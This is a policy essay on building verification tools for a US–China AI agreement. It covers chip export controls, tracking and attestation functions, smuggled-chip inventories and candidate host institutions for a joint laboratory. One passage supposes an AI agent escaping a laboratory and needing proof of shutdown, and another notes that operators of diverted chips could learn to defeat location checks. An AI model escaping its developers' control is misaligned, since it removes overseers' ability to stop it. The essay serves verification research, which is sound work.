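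A small site in a third country could still need a license for the chips themselves. BIS now requires one for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the remote-access control can apply to chips already installed abroad if a data center later changes how it uses them.

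Congress is likely to add more restrictions. On December 3 the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach three bills to the defense act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would further limit sales of chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had commented on the bills but not endorsed them.

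### The same functions for two purposes

Export controls depend on somebody being able to tell where a chip is and who uses it after the sale, but Ansari points out that the controls provide no way to find out. An AI agreement would have the same problem, and many of the same chip functions could solve it in both cases.

| Function | Use in enforcing export controls | Use in verifying an agreement |
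|---|---|---|
| Reporting a chip's location | Reveals that the chip has left its approved country | Confirms that the chip is at its declared site |
| Proving a chip's identity | Helps investigators trace a smuggler | Lets inspectors count chips without counting one twice |
| Reporting a chip's workload | Reveals a forbidden use | Confirms a declared training run |
| Requiring a license to operate | Lets Washington disable diverted chips | Stops work that exceeds an agreed limit |

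The United States is already adopting the first two for enforcement. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review's reporting, says the Chip Security Act would accept inspections, sworn statements or a location signal from the chip. In March 2026 the semiconductor industry's association said the requirements could be unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

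On November 30 Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software already covers more than 100,000 chips and verifies their identity and location for Commerce Department audits.

Later laws could go further. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version of the bill would have the Commerce Department study mechanisms for tamper prevention and workload verification, which could then become compulsory. Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to check for a valid license before connecting.

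Beijing objected to such functions before Washington required them. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips but published no technical evidence of backdoors. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would help hackers.

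If a location check reports only to the US government, China has good reason to treat it as a hostile device, even when customers know about the check and it is therefore not a hidden backdoor. People running diverted chips would have a strong incentive to defeat it, and some of what they learned could help a government cheat under a later agreement. It would also be hard to persuade Beijing that a function built to keep chips from China had become a neutral tool.

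Using the software early to enforce export controls would help verification somewhat, because smugglers would expose weaknesses that a laboratory test might miss, and engineers could fix them before a treaty relied on the software. But the Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, so it leaves out American data centers, which China would most want to check. The most advanced chips also can't legally be exported to Chinese data centers. The program would therefore give verifiers experience but cover few of the data centers that an agreement would need to monitor.

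A mutual system could avoid some of the suspicion by sending every report to both governments and leaving out any way to disable a chip. Dual signatures on the chips' certificates would also help. These safeguards are easier to build into a new device than to add to an American enforcement tool already in use.

### Smuggled chips in an honest inventory

An agreement would begin with each country declaring its chips, and a complete Chinese list would probably include some obtained in breach of US export controls. A US congressional committee concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed its model with restricted Nvidia chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server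 maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

The scale of chip diversion to China is disputed. In a statement reported by Infobae, Nvidia calls the known diversion "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing capacity. The US government is criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia, over suspected smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

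Each Nvidia chip has a unique identity, so American investigators could trace a declared chip to its first buyer and then to whoever diverted it. Washington could then prosecute the seller, close the route and put the Chinese owner on the Entity List, so China would suffer for declaring the chips honestly. If China left them out, its declaration would be false from the first day, and the omitted chips could run undeclared training.

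The United States could promise not to use the inventory for export enforcement. Such an amnesty would need a cut-off date. If it covered chips acquired up to the day of signing, buyers would hurry to smuggle more during the talks. If the cut-off were earlier, China would have a reason to hide chips acquired after it. Members of Congress who want stricter enforcement might also oppose forgiving past violations.

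The inventory could also leave out serial numbers. Some security chips in ordinary computers support direct anonymous attestation, which lets a device prove that it is genuine under a pseudonym. A verifier can tell when the same device responds twice, but not which device it is. Nvidia's attestation uses keys tied to individual chips, so the two countries would need new keys or an added device. Inspectors would also have to count the chips without reading their labels.

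### Whether controls help or hinder a deal

IFP wants both stricter export controls and preparation for verification with China. Its plan would close gaps in the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, giving the United States "more time and leverage" to manage the risks of automated AI research. With more compute than China, the United States could slow down for a while without being overtaken. China would also have more to gain from an agreement that restrained the leader, and Washington could offer chips in return for inspections.

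The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a comparable bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Ansari describes Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the treaty. A government can offer access to chips as a reward only if it can withhold them.

Washington also has to be able to lift the controls. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the AI Overwatch Act could make it harder for future administrations to loosen them. If Beijing expects Congress to keep the controls whatever China does, it has little reason to accept inspectors in exchange for chips. A large American lead in AI could also make Washington less interested in limits on its own developers.

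Controls may also weaken verification over time by giving China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may spread before the mechanisms for a treaty are ready. China might have pursued independence in chips anyway, so the controls are only part of the cause.

The evidence that controls obstruct technical cooperation is stronger than the evidence that they prevent talks. In 1979, new American controls blocked a seismic station that the Soviet Union had accepted, and after 2019 companies withdrew from standards work that they might legally have continued. But the chip controls did not prevent the United States and China from agreeing to an AI dialogue in September 2026. The leverage argument remains untested, because neither government has yet traded chips for verification. Even if it is right, exempting a small research project would give up little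 leverage, because a few dozen chips would not noticeably change the balance of computing power.

### Ways around the controls

Older chips are the simplest substitute, and many fall below the performance thresholds for the strictest controls. Researchers can use them to test power meters, network taps and recomputation, but not Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips, which the company introduced with the H100. If the Chinese partner is on the Entity List, even an old chip may need a license.

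With open hardware, each country could build a security processor from the same published design. Export controls might still make it difficult to manufacture one for a Chinese designer, because the November rule gives factories fewer ways to show that an advanced logic chip is not a restricted AI chip. An older manufacturing process should avoid this problem, since a simple security processor doesn't need the newest transistors. Open designs help least with the tamper-proof enclosure, because engineers may want to keep newly found weaknesses in it secret.

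Devices outside the chip avoid most of the controlled technology. An American team could test a published design for a gateway or power meter on Nvidia chips at home, while a Chinese team tested the same design on Chinese chips. Both could publish their results without having to explain how their chips work. But the teams would eventually have to connect their equipment, and shipping a prototype to a listed partner could again require a license.

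A specific license is the realistic solution for work with advanced chips or unpublished designs. The application could name the participants, limit the project to a fixed number of chips, one site and a public model, and treat the AI chips as sealed boxes. If an organization involved is on the Entity List, officials would judge the application by the policy in that organization's entry, so approval would be uncertain without support from senior officials.

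BIS could also issue a general license for verification research, so that each laboratory would not have to apply separately. Days after listing Huawei in May 2019, it issued a temporary general license that let American companies keep working with Huawei on 5G standards, and it renewed that license until August 2020. The lasting exemption for standards work took until 2024, so a project that needs Chinese and American engineers in the same laboratory by 2028 should seek a temporary license first.

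## Which institution could host the research

An application for an export license has to say who will take part and where, but American and Chinese engineers have no institution where they could work on verification together. A suitable host would have to pass five tests:

1. Both rivals can take part, and each can send engineers whom its own government believes.
2. The host can run real hardware. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed needs only one AI server for a first demonstration, while a trial of a trusted cluster needs a few dozen chips.
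3. It can keep some results confidential, such as a flaw that nobody has repaired yet.
4. Its work is lawful under both countries' export controls.
5. It can start soon. If governments want tools by 2028, the first experiments should run in 2027.

A lack of hardware is the easiest problem to fix, since 48 H100s would cost about $1.4 million at the price Baker and colleagues use, $30,000 per chip. The first test matters most because money can't make up for the absence of one of the two governments.

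### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to

The official US–China dialogue is the only candidate that both countries' leaders have endorsed. Trump and Xi agreed to it in Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry announced it before the White House did, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

Xi visited Washington in September. The United States and China set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, according to the White House fact sheet on the visit, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,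 noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described the next steps in a speech on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

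Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese government said there would be more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and of working with Xi on "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). News reports from Shenzhen describe the presidents' meeting but no separate session of the dialogue.

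None of these published terms includes verification. Exchanging methods of testing models is evaluation, and the incident channel depends on each government's willingness to report its own accidents. IFP had urged the two governments to use the dialogue to discuss verification technologies, but neither has publicly taken up the idea.

The promise on military decisions also came without any published way to check it. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", so it may not require either government to give up much. Xi and President Biden made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2024, and little further cooperation followed, according to Malay Mail (2026).

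The incident channel could create demand for verification, though. Suppose Beijing reported that an AI agent had escaped from a Chinese laboratory and that engineers had shut it down. Washington would want evidence that the agent was no longer running. The two governments could agree in advance on what evidence to provide, such as power readings or signed records from the chips, and their engineers would then be working on a small verification problem.

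### Whether the talks should stay modest

Before the Shenzhen meeting, the American analysts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

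There is a good practical case for modest talks. A joint laboratory would raise questions about chips and export licenses, on which the two governments are far apart, and a quarrel over those could also close the incident channel. Even the first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, drifted into politics and trade, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. It reports that Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists China's science and industry ministries in the delegation too, so inviting the right agencies does not guarantee a technical discussion.

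Chinese scholars have generally asked for more contact. *China US launch AI dialogue* reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI, and that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wanted to revive the official talks. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, argued that both governments must move quickly for the renewed dialogue to succeed. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now communicate more to put the presidents' understandings into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization wanted Washington to deal first with the friction it had created, including the new limits on remote access to chips. These scholars support talks on risk, but they do not ask for jointly built verification tools in their published remarks.

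The dialogue passes the first test and can protect confidential information, but it has no laboratory. Its greatest advantage is its authority over the license problem. The Treasury, which leads the talks, directed and wrote the November chip rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent would be well placed to request an exemption for a small verification project, but so far he has used his position to tighten the controls.

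Diplomats would also need technical bodies to do the work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that each country needs institutions that can assess AI capabilities and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. It expects the dialogue to take at least one or two years to develop a flexible structure, which could include technical channels between expert bodies. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. That staff could later run verification experiments, but waiting for the whole structure would use up much of the time before 2028.

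### Bodies with many members

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already connects government institutes that have technical staff. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. The members have tested models together, and some institutes examine unreleased models under confidentiality agreements. The network could start work on verification soon, but China is not a member.

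China has a possible counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several Chinese research institutions formed in 2025. One of those institutions, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, so inviting the association could immediately raise the license problem. The network could begin with a public standard for recomputation records, because that would require neither controlled chips nor Chinese membership.

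Both countries have a seat at the United Nations, whose General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write reports for governments. The panel could compare verification methods, and a favorable report might help other countries accept them. But it has no laboratory, its mandate excludes military uses of AI, and its purpose is to publish findings rather than protect secrets.

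American opposition is a larger obstacle. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. At APEC, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

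A laboratory that tests power meters would have no governing authority, so Washington could support one without contradicting Kratsios. The US government could defend that support more easily at home if the UN did not run the laboratory. The UN could still coordinate work by national laboratories, as the Geneva disarmament conference did with the Group of Scientific Experts.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and his government suggested Shanghai as the headquarters. Beijing would trust the organization, and Chinese laboratories could supply the equipment. But American engineers working there would be hosted by the state whose claims the tools are meant to check, and taking advanced American chips to Shanghai would require licenses. The organization is also supposed to promote the spread of AI and coordinate its governance, so Washington could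 hardly treat it as a neutral laboratory. It could still fund Chinese research that follows a common standard.

### The institute outside Vienna

Rival states have shared a permanent research institute before. In October 1972, scientific organizations from 12 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Laxenburg, near Vienna. President Lyndon Johnson's administration had proposed the institute about six years earlier. Researchers from East and West used mathematical models to study problems that crossed borders, such as energy supply and air pollution.

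The founders divided control of the institute. The first director, Howard Raiffa, was American, the chairman of the governing council, Jermen Gvishiani, was Soviet, and the two superpowers paid equal dues. Neutral Austria provided a former imperial palace to house the institute. The members were academies and similar bodies rather than governments, so East German scientists could join even though the United States did not yet recognize their state. Gvishiani was also the Soviet premier's son-in-law, which gave the institute a direct connection to the leadership in Moscow.

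IIASA's work on acid rain is the most useful precedent for AI. Its researchers developed RAINS, a model that calculates how sulfur from one country's power plants and factories damages forests and lakes in another. European governments used it to negotiate a 1994 agreement to cut sulfur emissions. They could argue about how much each country should cut while relying on the same calculations. A shared method for counting training compute would serve the same purpose in negotiations over AI. But RAINS helped governments set limits, and it did not have to withstand deliberate deception by a state.

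The institute came under strain when relations between the superpowers worsened. The Reagan administration ended US government support, partly because officials suspected that Soviet intelligence was using the institute, and the National Academy of Sciences withdrew at the end of 1982. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the US membership with private money, so American scientists could keep taking part. Britain's Royal Society also left.

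IIASA survived because one academy could replace another and because its researchers handled few secrets. A verification laboratory would be more vulnerable. Private donors could pay its staff, but they could not replace an export license that Washington had withdrawn. Suspicion of spying would also do more damage because its engineers would be studying flaws in security hardware. The IIASA model works best for the governing structure and for research that everyone can publish, while the hardware needs stricter access rules.

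### A laboratory in a third country

Switzerland or Singapore could host a small laboratory governed much as IIASA was, with equal voting rights and leaders from both rivals. The laboratory could start in an existing data center. One cabinet would be enough to test a gateway, as Lucid Labs' program in California shows on the American side, and a few racks would be enough to try recomputation on a public model. The host could supply the AI servers, and each country could bring its own monitoring devices and take them home for inspection.

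Singapore has a government-backed AI safety institute at Nanyang Technological University and has hosted discussions of AI safety research between American and Chinese scientists. However, the November chip rule requires licenses for Singapore and four other countries, but not for Switzerland. An American operator in Singapore could obtain chips more easily, but would make the site less neutral for China.

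Export controls still apply in a neutral country, however. Showing a Chinese engineer an unpublished American chip design can count as an export even in Geneva. The organization behind RISC-V, an open standard for processors with American and Chinese members, moved its legal seat to Switzerland in 2020 because some members worried about US trade restrictions. Engineers can mostly discuss its main product, a public specification, without a license. But a laboratory that wants to examine Nvidia's security circuits could not avoid export controls by moving.

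Neutrality would not keep spies away either. In 2018 the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers after an attempted hack of the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Dutch officials said the men planned to travel next to a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, that analyzed samples for that body. A verification laboratory would also attract spies, including some from states outside the project. Keeping valuable models and chip designs out of the building would limit what an intruder could steal, but it would not protect a list of unrepaired flaws. Each team could store that list in its own country and bring only the flaws ready for joint repair.

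The third-country laboratory can pass all five tests if the American and Chinese governments both approve it. Without their approval, it would be an ordinary private laboratory, and neither government would have a reason to trust its results. A host country could prepare the room, the access rules and a draft license application before seeking approval, so the two governments would have less to decide.

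### What scientists could do without waiting

Unofficial meetings are the easiest way to begin. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading American, Chinese and other scientists since 2023. At the dialogues' September 2024 meeting in Venice, participants called on states, companies and philanthropists to create "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds". The Venice statement's signatories included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, who have both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize.

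The Venice statement proposes that governments first use verification methods to check their own developers' claims about model safety. Later, states might use the methods to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories wanted international teams to develop and stress-test the methods so that people around the world would trust the results. The statement is one of the clearest endorsements of joint development by scientists from both countries.

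The Venice statement's signatories wanted the funds to grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development. Verification research could start with much less. If IFP's estimate of barely 50 specialists is right and each costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), $25 million a year would double their number. Separate funds could pay American and Chinese teams under the same research plan, so neither government would have to send money to the other's laboratories. But the statement is an appeal, and its signatories cannot pay for the work themselves or make their governments accept it.

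Other unofficial channels have broader agendas. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) published the consensus of a dialogue on the digital economy. Participants agreed that AI poses systemic risks "that no single country can address alone" and saw expert negotiations as a possible way to make progress on tariffs and the Entity List. A group like this could propose a license exemption, but computer scientists are better placed to choose the first experiments.

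Scientists' dialogues only partly pass the first test. The researchers may trust one another, but an adviser who meets foreign colleagues four days a year cannot assure a security ministry that a device is clean. The 1986 seismic stations succeeded partly because Velikhov had Gorbachev's permission. Scientists today could publish a test plan on their own, then ask both governments to name official observers for the first experiment. Publishing the work would also avoid most license problems, but the scientists would need another institution to run the hardware and keep flaws confidential.

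### An American consortium that opens later

IFP's proposed American consortium, AIVEC, would probably be the fastest to run a serious experiment, because it would have access to the chips, data centers and specialists it needed. It could keep flaws secret, and its domestic work would need few export licenses if the staff had the right citizenship or residency. Its obvious failing is that it would not include China at the start.

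Opening the consortium to Chinese engineers later would help only if important choices had not yet been made. Keeping choices open matters most for the tamper-proof enclosure and the cryptography in a security chip, so the consortium should publish its requirements for both early and make the final choices only when Chinese engineers can contribute.

The consortium could also start alongside a separate Chinese program that runs on Chinese chips, with both programs using the same public model and test plan. This would be parallel development, but a joint laboratory could later build on the two trained teams and their comparable results. If the political talks failed, each country would still have tools for checking its own developers.

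No candidate passes all five tests today. The best available combination is a third-country laboratory to host the shared experiments and the official dialogue to approve the staff and licenses. Scientists could draft the first test plan now, while national programs build prototypes. The laboratory should start with a narrow job, such as connecting an American and a Chinese gateway to the same server and finding out why their records differ. That experiment needs no secret model and would show both governments whether the institution can work before they trust it with anything more sensitive.

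| Host | Both rivals | Real hardware | Confidential results | Lawful under both sides' controls | First experiment in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official US–China dialogue | Yes | No | Yes | Yes for talks; could help with licenses | Only through another host |
| International Network | No, China is absent | Yes, at members' institutes | Yes | Yes among current members | Yes, without China |
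| UN scientific panel | Experts from both, but US opposition | No | No | Yes for published work | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | US participation unlikely | Possible | Unproven | Licenses needed for advanced US chips | Unlikely |
| Third-country laboratory | Yes, if both approve | Yes | Yes, with strict access rules | Yes, with licenses | Possible at an existing site |
| Scientists' dialogues | Yes, but unofficially | No | Limited | Yes for published work | Only through another host |
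| AIVEC | No, the US starts alone | Yes | Yes | Yes at home; licenses may be needed once China joins | Yes, without China |
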